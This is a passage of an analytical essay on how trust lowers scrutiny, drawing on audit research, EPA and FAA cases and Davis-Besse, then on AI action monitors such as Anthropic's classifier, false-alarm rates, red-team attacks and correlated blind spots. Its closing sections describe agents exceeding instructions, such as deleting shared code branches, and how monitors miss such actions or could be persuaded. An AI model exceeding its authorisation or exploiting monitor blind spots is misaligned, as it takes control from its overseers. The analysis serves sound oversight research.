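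Lee attributes the second result to overconfidence, which the pay may trigger. The effect was strongest where overconfidence seemed most likely, for example on committees with less experience and weaker outside accountability. It was also stronger where members owned more shares, but that also fits a simpler explanation, since a complaint about misconduct can threaten the share price. Neither explanation requires members to trust the managers, so a researcher who assumed that a committee was lax because of the managers' good record could easily be wrong.

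### What a pleasant audit does to an auditor

External auditors spend much more time with managers than committee members do. Kerler (2005) recalls in *The Effects of Auditors' Trust in Client Management on Auditors' Judgments* that employees of the audit firm Arthur Andersen had permanent offices at Enron, celebrated birthdays with its staff and joined them on ski trips. An evaluator embedded at an AI company could become just as close to the people she works with.

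Kerler tested whether a good experience with managers makes auditors trust them and expect less fraud. In his experiment, 89 professional auditors read about a furniture manufacturer and imagined having audited it the year before. They all read that the managers were competent, that they themselves had rated the risk of fraud as medium last year, and that a checklist of 20 warning signs had turned up the same three in both years.

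Each auditor read one of two descriptions of last year's audit. In the pleasant version, the managers were respectful and well prepared, often had lunch with the auditor, and made a small correction to the accounts without hesitation. In the unpleasant version, they were hostile and unprepared, often argued, and put off responding to the proposed correction. The auditors then rated this year's fraud risk and how much they trusted the managers.

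Auditors who read the pleasant version trusted the managers much more, and which version they read explained over half the variation in trust. Auditors who trusted the managers more rated the risk of fraud lower (a correlation of −0.55). After Kerler adjusted for trust, the version made no further difference to the risk rating. He points out that managers might exploit this by being friendly and making small corrections to "soften up" an auditor before trying to deceive her in a later year.

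The experiment comes close to testing the first two links in the chain from good reports to missed faults, but the pleasant managers earned trust largely through courtesy rather than a record of accurate figures. The auditors also only rated the risk of fraud and didn't have to plan any checks. A lower rating should lead to fewer checks, since auditors should plan more work when they think fraud is likely.

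An earlier experiment by Shaub, which Kerler describes, varied the company's record more directly. Auditors who learned of errors in last year's inventory thought this year's was more likely to be overstated and were more likely to want extra checks. That is a reasonable response to a bad record, so it isn't evidence that a good record makes auditors complacent.

### Why the same experiment supports both sides

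Kerler and his supervisor, Larry Killough, published the experiment in 2009, and later researchers cite that version as evidence that auditors can trust managers and remain sceptical. Its conclusion differs from the dissertation's because the dissertation analysed all 89 auditors as one group, whereas the published version separated those who had read about a pleasant audit from those who had read about an unpleasant one. Among auditors who had read about the unpleasant audit, those who trusted the managers more rated the risk of fraud lower. Trust had no detectable effect on the rating among those who had read about the pleasant audit.

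Both results can be true of the same people. Suppose everyone who read the pleasant version trusts the managers and sees little risk of fraud, with only small, random differences in trust and risk ratings. Suppose also that among those who read the unpleasant version, the most distrustful auditors see a high risk and the others a moderate one. Across the whole sample, auditors with more trust would then give lower risk ratings, even though trust doesn't predict the ratings among those who read the pleasant version.

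For his dissertation, Kerler considered adding a term that would let the effect of trust differ after good and bad audits. He left it out because it overlapped too closely with the other variables for him to interpret the results. The dissertation's main result therefore assumes that trust has the same effect in both cases, an assumption the published version rejects.

The published version goes too far in concluding that auditors stay sceptical after satisfying audits. If a pleasant audit lowered everyone's risk rating by the same amount, trust would not predict the ratings within that group, even though everyone in it had become less wary. The dissertation's figures imply that auditors who read the pleasant version did rate the risk lower, on average, than those who read the unpleasant one. A neutral version would have helped to show whether good manners reassured one group or bad manners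 alarmed the other. The pleasant group also had only 43 auditors, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time.

A much larger experiment found that auditors didn't respond at all to their firm's rating of a client's integrity when planning their work. *Establishing a baseline for assessing the frequency of auditors' comments* (2008) reports on 152 managers and 342 seniors at five of the six largest audit firms, who worked through a fraud case in which that rating varied. It is good if a high rating didn't make them relax, but a low rating should have made them more careful and didn't. Perhaps auditors give less weight to a rating in a file than to how a manager has behaved towards them.

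### Can auditors be both trusting and sceptical?

Aschauer, Fink and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and Professional Skepticism in the Relationship between Auditors and Clients*, make the fullest case that auditors can trust clients and remain sceptical. They first interviewed seven auditors and five people at client companies, mostly finance chiefs and other senior staff. The interviewees mainly understood trust as belief in the other person's integrity and goodwill, and most saw no conflict between trust and scepticism. One auditor said a client could share all his worries with him but still had to fix whatever was wrong in the books.

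The interviews suggested that trust might even help in several ways. Auditors may compensate for it. One said that when he was closely involved with a client, he ran extra checks on every piece of information to keep his critical distance. Clients may also tell a trusted auditor more. The head of accounting at one company said she could raise sensitive problems in her books without fearing that the auditor would use them against her. If the two sides argue less, the auditor also has more time for the difficult parts of the audit.

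Aschauer and colleagues then surveyed auditors and clients in Germany. They phoned 6,500 auditors, and 1,642 agreed to take part. To stop auditors from choosing their favourite client, they asked each auditor to send a questionnaire to the client whose name came first in the alphabet. Auditors rated their own trust in the client's managers, and the managers rated the auditor's scepticism, without either seeing the other's answers.

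In the 233 auditor-client pairs with complete data, clients rated auditors as more sceptical when the auditors trusted them more. An auditor one standard deviation higher on trust scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on scepticism (coefficient 0.24). This association is modest, and the analysis explained only about 8% of the variation in scepticism, even with age, gender, firm size and the length of the auditor-client relationship included. The result was similar when clients rated the probability that their auditor would detect a manipulation of the accounts.

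Clients are in a poor position to judge this because they can see how many questions an auditor asks, but not how she weighs the answers. If an auditor has missed a fraud, the only people at the client who know about it are those who committed or concealed it, and they are unlikely to disclose it in a survey. The study therefore doesn't show that trusting auditors found more errors.

Some of the statements that clients rated have little to do with checking, such as that the auditor finds learning exciting or is self-confident. A client who gets on well with the auditor might agree with all of them. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and Aschauer and colleagues accept that it may have strengthened the association.

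The survey probably also missed the most important cases, those in which an auditor trusted a dishonest client. If the auditor had discovered the dishonesty, she would often have lost or dropped the client before the survey. If she hadn't, the data would show her as trusting, and the client might well praise her scepticism.

The study's own figures contain a puzzle too. Besides trust in managers' goodwill, Aschauer and colleagues measured confidence in their ability, and they constructed the two scores to be uncorrelated. Since the other variables had little influence, each score's effect in the main analysis should be close to its simple correlation with scepticism, but the figures don't match:

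| Auditor's view of the client | Simple correlation with scepticism | Coefficient in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in goodwill | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Confidence in ability | 0.28 | −0.06 |

The paper reports no simple correlation between trust and scepticism but doesn't explain why. The figures would make sense if the labels for trust and confidence in the client's ability were swapped in one of its tables. If the mistake is in the main analysis, the headline result is about confidence in the client's ability, not trust.

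Aschauer and colleagues conclude that regulators won't make auditors more sceptical by keeping them apart from clients, and they prefer outside reviews of auditors' work to compulsory rotation. A survey of opinions can't support conclusions that strong. They also cite contrary evidence from real audits. Bamber and Iyer found that auditors at the largest firms who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the client's preferred accounting, and Svanberg and Öhman found the same at smaller firms. Aschauer and colleagues regard this as excessive familiarity, not trust. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but an auditor may find it hard to tell when her trust has become excessive familiarity.

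Part of the disagreement is about what scepticism means. If it means presuming some dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise, an auditor who trusts a manager is less sceptical by definition, but if it only means keeping a questioning mind, she can trust him and still be sceptical. Researchers also measure scepticism differently. Nolder and Kadous (2018) point out in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory* that some treat it as a personality trait, while others call an auditor more sceptical if she thinks a misstatement is more likely or demands more evidence.

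The same auditor could therefore count as less sceptical in Kerler's experiment and more sceptical in the German survey. For example, after five years of working with an honest finance chief, she might rate the risk of fraud as low, probably correctly, and still ask him where every large figure came from. Neither study measured how many figures auditors traced back to the records or how many errors they found.

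### Deferring to competent managers

Earned trust includes belief in the other party's competence as well as its honesty, and the belief in competence may be what makes overseers give way. In *Competence trust, goodwill trust and negotiation power in auditor-client relationships*, Maresch, Aschauer and Fink (2019) ran experiments with 149 auditors and 116 finance chiefs in which the two sides disagreed about whether some debts missing from the accounts were large enough to matter. Auditors were less likely to stand up to a finance chief they considered highly competent, and finance chiefs deferred to competent auditors in the same way, but belief in the other side's goodwill made no difference.

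Deferring to competent people is often sensible because they are more likely to be right. But a finance chief who knows the accounting rules better than the auditor can still misapply them on purpose, and his skill makes a bad argument harder to spot. An evaluator of an AI company could easily defer too much as well, since the company's engineers usually know more about its systems than she does. She may give way on a technical point without noticing that she needed to find out whether they had reported every test.

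Goodwill did seem to matter in another of Kerler's studies, about when a company should record its revenue. Auditors who trusted the managers' intentions were more committed to supporting the managers' preferred method, and more committed auditors found that method more acceptable. The client's financial importance to the auditor's office had no such effect. The finding on goodwill conflicts with Maresch and colleagues' result. Both disputes left room for judgement, so it isn't obvious why goodwill should matter in one and not the other.

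### What suspicion costs

If trust makes auditors too lenient, they could try to be more suspicious of everyone. Harding, Azim and colleagues, in *A Consideration of Literature on Trust and Distrust*, treat distrust as separate from a lack of trust, and think auditors may fail as often by distrusting too little as by trusting too much. But they also warn that more distrust could do unintended harm, for example by making managers stop cooperating.

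The American Accounting Association's *You Catch More Flies with Honey* summarises an experiment with 219 working people who had dealt with external auditors. Each played an operations manager in a dispute about whether the company should lower the value of obsolete inventory. When the auditor was more sceptical than participants expected, they felt more negative towards the auditor and cooperated less as a result.

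The experiment also tested ways for the auditor to soften the effect. An apology didn't significantly help, nor did explaining that professional standards required the extra scepticism, but a brief compliment did. Among participants who faced a highly sceptical auditor, 51% shared contradictory evidence after a compliment, compared with 23% without one.

That difference shows the value of the compliment rather than the harm done by scepticism. A stronger sign of harm is that extra scepticism improved the evidence auditors obtained only when they also dealt with the bad feeling. But the participants were role-playing, and a real auditor can insist on seeing records, so losing a manager's goodwill may do little more than slow her down. The loss is more serious when she needs information she doesn't know to ask for, like the AI company's admission in February about its broken filter.

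The theory behind the experiment is that people react badly to scepticism they didn't expect. If that is right, relaxing makes it harder for an overseer to resume her checks, and she won't notice this until later. A company that has sent her its logs every month will hardly mind another request, but a company whose logs she hasn't opened for a year may take the same request as an accusation. She will probably sense this when she considers asking, which gives her another reason to put it off.

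A bad relationship doesn't guarantee more scrutiny either. Mokhtar, Bauer and Hillison found in an experiment that auditors were less likely to challenge aggressive reporting if the client had been rude to them, unless the experimenters prompted them to cope with the rudeness. Their survey suggests that such rudeness is more common than earlier research had shown. The University of Florida's *Uncooperative clients can undermine audit quality, according to new study* (2025) describes how a young auditor can notice inconsistencies in a client's financial reports, get only vague explanations, and hesitate to press harder. In Kerler's experiment, auditors thought hostile managers were more likely to commit fraud, so auditors may well be more suspicious of unpleasant clients even when they are less willing to confront them.

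## Do regulators inspect less when firms report their own violations?

Studies of auditors mostly measure what auditors think or say they would do. But regulators keep records of their inspections, so researchers can find out whether reporting its own violations changed how often a firm was inspected.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has encouraged firms to report their own violations since 1995 through its Audit Policy. EPA lowers the penalty if a firm reports a violation within 21 days of discovering it, corrects it (usually within 60 days), and takes steps to stop it from happening again. Penalties normally have two parts, one based on the seriousness of the violation and one that recovers the money the firm saved by breaking the law. EPA waives all of the part based on seriousness if the firm found the violation through a systematic programme of internal checks, and 75% of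 it otherwise. It can still recover the money the firm saved. Repeat violations and violations that caused serious harm don't qualify.

The policy doesn't promise fewer inspections, and EPA's official position was that firms' own audits did not replace inspections. Its staff disagreed about whether a disclosure was a good sign. One inspector told the researchers Michael Toffel and Jodi Short that she would be less suspicious of a firm that disclosed a violation. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that made mistakes in one area was probably making them in others.

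### What happened after firms disclosed

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators shifted inspections away from firms that disclosed violations. These firms then complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter scrutiny was warranted.

An earlier working paper with the same title, by Toffel and Short (2008), gives the size of the effects. It covers 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. Toffel and Short matched each of the 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had disclosed nothing but had an identical record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the previous two years. They then compared how the two groups changed, following them for up to five years after the disclosure. Anything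 that affected both groups equally, such as a change of president, should therefore cancel out.

After disclosing, facilities received 17% fewer inspections than expected from the comparison group's experience. They also had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and ruptured tanks. This was about 0.35 fewer a year, compared with an average of 1.7 before disclosure.

In the working paper, inspections and accidental releases each fell by 23% at facilities with clean records, meaning those with no violations or enforcement actions in the year of the disclosure or the two years before it. At facilities with worse records, inspections didn't detectably change, and the 7% fall in releases could easily have been due to chance. Regulators therefore seem to have relaxed only where it was safe. But the difference between the two groups' falls in releases was statistically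 borderline (p = 0.06), so the evidence that facilities with clean records improved is stronger than the evidence that the others didn't.

The inspectors may also have been right partly by luck. Toffel and Short point out that people tend to interpret an ambiguous signal as confirming what they already believe. An inspector who did this would go easier on a well-regarded firm after a disclosure, whether or not the disclosure was informative.

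Disclosing may not have caused the improvement. A facility might have hired a better environmental manager who began internal audits, reported the violations, and replaced the old tanks. Toffel and Short found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before the disclosures, but such a manager could have arrived in the same year. This hardly matters to an inspector deciding where to go next, because she could still have taken the disclosure as a sign that the facility was becoming safer.

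The reduction was also modest. A clean facility that used to be inspected once a year would miss about one inspection every four years. That is a much smaller reduction than the evaluator's, who stopped opening the logs altogether, and it probably left most of the deterrent in place.

### Did firms confess only to small things?

Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) were less impressed by the Audit Policy. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, they compared violations that firms disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those EPA found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17% of the others. The average fine for a disclosed violation, before any reduction, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in cases EPA handled through its own administrative process and more than $500,000 in cases that went to federal court.

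Of the 600 violations described in an EPA newsletter promoting the policy, 511 seem to have been failures by the telephone company GTE to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. A fire department would want to know about the batteries, but nothing had leaked from them.

Firms may disclose small violations just because doing so lowers the penalty they can expect. Suppose a firm thinks EPA has a 10% chance of discovering a violation. If the firm says nothing, it will pay 10% of the penalty on average. If it discloses, it pays only the money it saved by breaking the law, and EPA waives the rest. So it should disclose if those savings are less than 10% of the penalty. GTE had saved only $52,264, about 2% of its total penalty, and EPA waived the remaining $2.38 million. A factory that has put off buying expensive pollution equipment may have saved so much that it would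 do better to keep quiet.

Pfaff and colleagues also speculate about a more worrying explanation, that a firm might confess to hundreds of minor faults to distract EPA from a major one. They have no direct evidence that any firm did this. But even well-meant disclosures could divert a regulator's attention, because someone has to process them. EPA said that by 2015 the number of disclosures had strained its ability to resolve them promptly. It now uses an automated system that waives the penalty for many routine chemical-reporting violations, and it spot-checks these disclosures.

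The policy still seems to attract few disclosures of serious violations. According to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, EPA reported that about 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and that it refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than 12 times. Either firms rarely disclosed such violations, or EPA rarely classified them that way.

This weakens the case for treating disclosure as a sign of good character. Toffel and Short argue that disclosing violations is more credible than joining most voluntary programmes, because the firm must pay for internal audits and risks attracting the regulator's attention. But a firm hiding a large violation could easily accept that expense and risk to disclose a batch of missing forms.

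### Do the improvements answer the objection?

Toffel and Short's results partly answer this. Even if most firms disclosed only trivial faults, their disclosures were followed by fewer real accidents, such as spills and ruptured tanks. If disclosure had usually been a distraction, we would expect no improvement, or possibly more accidents as inspectors looked elsewhere.

However, the firms themselves report the figures for accidental releases. A firm willing to hide a major violation might also leave a spill out of its annual report, and with fewer inspections the omission would be less likely to be caught, so its reported improvement might not be real. For honest firms, the figures probably understate the improvement, because a firm that starts auditing itself should notice and report more of its spills. Their true improvement could therefore be larger than 20%.

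Accidental releases also don't include pollution from routine operations. A factory could repair its tanks and still exceed its permit's limit on chimney emissions every day, which is the kind of violation Pfaff and colleagues worried about.

A violation usually enters a firm's compliance record because an inspector cites it, so a firm may look more compliant when inspectors come less often. Counting citations per inspection would help, but inspectors might also overlook more at a firm they like. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, acknowledged that a regulator might favour a firm by inspecting it more leniently. A measure that depends on neither the firm nor its inspectors, such as an air monitor outside the factory fence, would be better evidence.

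Only 0.15% of the disclosed violations that Pfaff and colleagues examined came under the Clean Air Act, but Toffel and Short measured Clean Air Act inspections. If the firms in Toffel and Short's sample were typical, regulators checked them less for air pollution after they had disclosed a different kind of violation, usually a failure to report chemicals. Lee and See would call this trust that lacks specificity. It may be reasonable if the same manager is responsible for both chemical reporting and air pollution, but admitting a reporting failure is weak evidence that a firm follows air pollution rules.

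### Why firms keep their promises

Under the Audit Policy, regulators ask firms to promise to keep checking themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used data on Clean Air Act facilities from 1993 to 2003 to study when firms kept such promises. Firms were more likely to do so if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Firms with poor records were less likely to keep their promises.

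The first two findings are compatible, even though close surveillance is itself a kind of threat. A firm that expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to maintain its internal checks, while one that signs up to escape a particular penalty has less reason to continue once the danger has passed. EPA sometimes made such threats openly, as when it wrote to small steel mills inviting them to disclose violations before it and the states increased inspections there.

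Fear of getting caught also affects whether firms disclose. The studies that Toffel and Short reviewed in 2007 found that firms were more likely to report their own violations after a recent inspection or prosecution, or if they operated in an industry or region with many inspections. So inspections encourage firms to disclose and then to keep their promises, while disclosure leads regulators to inspect them less.

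That need not undermine the arrangement. If only a few firms disclose and each loses a quarter of its inspections, inspectors still visit them most years, and they can see their competitors being inspected at the usual rate. The danger comes if the arrangement succeeds, so that most firms in an industry disclose, their records improve, and the agency moves its inspectors to another industry. Each firm then sees few inspections, whether of itself or its competitors. That removes both the conditions under which firms kept their promises and the deterrent that mattered in the inspection game, though the firms' reports could remain reassuring for some time.

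Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. Their study compared firms under different levels of surveillance, but it didn't test what happens when a regulator withdraws after years of good results. A firm that has built a competent auditing department might keep it running out of habit or professional pride. In December 2025, EPA told its staff to put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement (Fish and Walkley 2026, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*). If inspections also fall, researchers could see whether firms that promised to audit themselves still do.

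### Southwest Airlines

Official investigations of two well-known failures give details about how an inspector comes to overlook a serious problem, which averages over hundreds of facilities don't show. But the investigations are also more prone to hindsight bias.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a programme much like EPA's, in which airlines can avoid penalties by disclosing violations and correcting them. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. It should have grounded the planes until it had inspected them, but they made another 1,451 flights over about nine days. The FAA supervisor who oversaw the airline's maintenance knew they were still flying. Southwest later found cracks in several of them.

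The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2008 that the FAA office had an "overly collaborative" relationship with Southwest. One of the office's inspectors had repeatedly raised concerns about how the airline tracked mandatory safety orders. Yet the FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with those orders since 1999, and had not carried out 21 key inspections for at least five years.

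Commercial pressure and personal closeness explain the supervisor's decision to let the planes fly better than complacency or workload does. Grounding 46 planes would have cost Southwest money and disrupted its flights, and the airline's contact with the FAA was a former inspector from the same office. The supervisor may also have trusted Southwest to complete the checks quickly, which would have made a few more days seem harmless. Complacency doesn't explain the decision, because he had an accurate report of the violation and didn't need to search for anything. Workload is a poor explanation too, because telling an airline to ground its planes takes less time than investigating it. The inspector general recommended rotating supervisors, which makes more sense as a remedy for closeness than for overwork.

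The missing inspections are harder to explain. The office may have put them off because it trusted Southwest or because it had too few inspectors. Workload would be the better explanation if the office had fallen just as far behind with airlines it distrusted, while trust would be more plausible if it had fallen behind mainly with Southwest. Either way, an earlier review of how the airline tracked safety orders might have caught the problem before Southwest had anything to disclose.

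### The Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Less than half an inch of stainless steel lining held in the high-pressure coolant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but hadn't recognised their significance. According to GAO, NRC also carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions because it considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer.

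That comes close to an official finding that earned trust reduced checking and let a fault go undetected. But the NRC's own review also cited staff shortages and other plants in the region that needed more attention. Trust and workload probably worked together, because an office without enough inspectors has to neglect some plants and can use their reputations to choose which.

Commercial pressure played a larger part in a later decision. After dangerous cracks were found in the nozzles that pass through another plant's reactor lid, NRC asked operators of vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned spring shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close FirstEnergy's plant, but the agency then let it run until mid-February. NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy.

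FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that its employees had knowingly given NRC false information while arguing for the delay, and it agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million. NRC had relied on the company's account of its own inspections when the company had a strong reason to mislead it. An independent inspection of the lid that autumn would have been very useful, but it would have required the shutdown that FirstEnergy was trying to avoid.

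Regulators should be judged by whether they followed their own standards, given what they knew at the time. The earlier signs of corrosion look alarming in hindsight because we know about the hole, but the staff who negotiated over the shutdown were worried about cracked nozzles and didn't know that the lid itself was corroding. Even so, both agencies fell short of their own standards in at least one respect. FAA's supervisor knew that the planes were overdue for mandatory checks. NRC's estimate of the risk at Davis-Besse was too low, according to GAO, but even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted.

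The lighter inspections in earlier years are harder to condemn. Sending scarce inspectors to plants with worse records is a reasonable policy, even though it will sometimes miss a serious fault at a plant with a good record. Investigators examined Davis-Besse because something had gone wrong there, and they had no similar reason to examine well-regarded plants where fewer inspections did no harm. To judge the policy, they would need to compare inspection hours and later faults at all the plants the NRC considered good performers.

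## Can AI monitors keep checking when people stop?

An agency with too few inspectors has to neglect some plants, and people who approve an agent's commands soon stop reading them. An AI monitor can review every action and doesn't get tired. In the experiment with paid testers, people blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked about the same share throughout. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already run such monitors during training, testing and everyday use (METR, 2026).

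### From the log to the human reviewer

Monitoring often happens in stages, because a thorough review of every action would be slow and expensive. Software logs the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any reasoning the agent writes down. A cheap filter checks every action and flags those that might be dangerous. A more capable model, or the same model given more time, then rates how dangerous each flagged action is. If the rating exceeds the developer's threshold, the system blocks the action. Finally, a person reviews the doubtful cases.

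Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project's code, and the agent starts deleting them from a server that her colleagues also use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking. If that check flags the command, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. Here it should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer. The agent then receives the reason and can try something safer. The system prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier doesn't check some actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder.

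The later stages receive only part of the log. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and the tool output because an attacker may have planted instructions in it. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. A human reviewer sees only the cases that earlier stages pass on, so she can't catch what the filter misses.

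Leaving out the agent's reasoning can also make a monitor less effective. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A monitor that reads the reasoning may find a bad intention behind commands that look harmless, and one that checks actions may catch a dangerous-looking command from an agent that hides its intention.

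### A thousand false alarms

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It catches nine of the ten and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 alarms is real. Most alarms are false, even though the monitor classifies about 99.9% of actions correctly, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless actions.

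A person who reviews these alarms soon learns to dismiss them. If she reads the first 100 carefully, she has about a 40% chance of finding nothing wrong in any of them. If she then dismisses the rest unread, she will be right about 99% of the time, and she won't hear about the exceptions unless someone notices the damage. If she recognises only a third of the real alarms, she and the monitor together stop three harmful actions out of ten, although the monitor flagged nine.

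The developer could instead let the monitor block everything it flags, which would stop all nine but also interrupt 1,000 harmless actions. Anthropic's design makes these interruptions tolerable by sending the refusal to the agent, which can usually recover from a false alarm with one retry, without needing the user's attention.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but more harmful actions get through. Among the monitors tested in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates). Anthropic's two stages show the same trade-off. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions that had gone too far. Applied to a million actions with ten harmful ones, the rates would give these results:

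| | False alarms | Harmful actions caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the example | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 112 |
| Anthropic's quick filter alone | 85,000 | 9.3 | 1 in 9,100 |
| Anthropic's filter and second look | 4,000 | 8.3 | 1 in 480 |

With so many false alarms, the number of blocks is a poor measure of how much good a monitor does. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, so Gusto could see the same figure even if its agents never did anything dangerous.

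### How Anthropic tested its classifier

The classifier missed about nine of the 52 real actions (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excluded harmful actions that nobody noticed. A monitor may well miss those more often.

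According to Anthropic, the classifier recognised the danger in most of the misses it examined, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes to the code, as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent, so even a monitor that doesn't tire can evidently give too much weight to precedent.

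Anthropic also had an outside red team, Apollo Research, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic improved it, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

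Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement seems to extend to attacks Anthropic had not studied. If the classifier at first missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, its results on them imply a new miss rate of about 8%. The attacks were all synthetic and came from one red team, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

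Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions planted in material that an agent reads could hijack the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% succeeded with the classifier off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

Results from ordinary use also favour the classifier. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions with the classifier, compared with 6.3% under manual approval. The rate was lower with the classifier at every level of severity, but users may have chosen manual approval for riskier tasks.

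The percentages also depend on which sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, ten of which contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all ten. If they flag 160 manual sessions and 400 automatic ones in total, serious harm will appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.5% of the flagged automatic ones, even though the two modes are equally safe.

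The grades may also be unreliable, because the model that graded the sessions had to judge what the user had asked for, and the classifier made most of its mistakes on that same judgement. The harmful actions the classifier misses tend to look authorised. If the grader made the same mistake, it would count those actions as requested, and the automatic sessions would look safer than they were. A sample graded by people who knew what the users had wanted would help show whether this happened.

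### When two monitors share a blind spot

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the monitors are identical, the second adds nothing, and 10% still get through. More generally, if each monitor has a miss rate of p and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is p² + ρp(1 − p). A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent monitors.

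A monitor can also share blind spots with the agent it watches. If an agent mistakes a database for a test copy and deletes it, a monitor built on a similar model may make the same mistake. When Anthropic described its classifier, both the classifier and the agents it watched ran on Claude models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing a monitor from another company may therefore help less as models improve. *Great Models Think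 Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that people are also deferring more to AI oversight because models' remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

Exam questions are very different from monitoring, and some wrong answers tempt everyone. The 60% figure also measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it can't be used as the correlation in the formula. To estimate that correlation, researchers would have to run several monitors on the same harmful actions and count the actions that all of them miss.

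### Do AI graders favour their own work?

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade answers against criteria that a program could verify. When an answer failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written the answer themselves. GPT-5 showed the most extreme bias and was about 20 times more likely to overrate its own code than code by unrelated models. But it graded 97% of the code criteria correctly, so these errors were rare. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

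*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that earlier studies confused favouritism with good judgement, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. That objection doesn't apply here, because the program had confirmed that the answers failed. A model is especially likely to miss its own faults, but favouritism may not be the cause. A model that misunderstands a task when it writes the code will probably misunderstand it again when it grades the code.

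*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that the layout of a conversation also matters. Models judged an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier contribution than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve insecure code. Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Starting a new conversation is an easy way to avoid the problem.

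A developer could easily overlook this leniency, because it is weaker or absent when a model judges someone else's work, and developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples. In one test, a model rated code in the same response that contained the code. Given one correct and one faulty piece, it would rate the correct one higher 99% of the time if another model had written the code, but 89% of the time if it had written the code itself.

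Good presentation can sway some AI graders as well as people. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), models chose between two answers with the same content, only one of which displayed citations. GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time, while the Claude and DeepSeek models chose it about half the time, as an unbiased grader would. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted models' judgements about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Both results support Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from its classifier.

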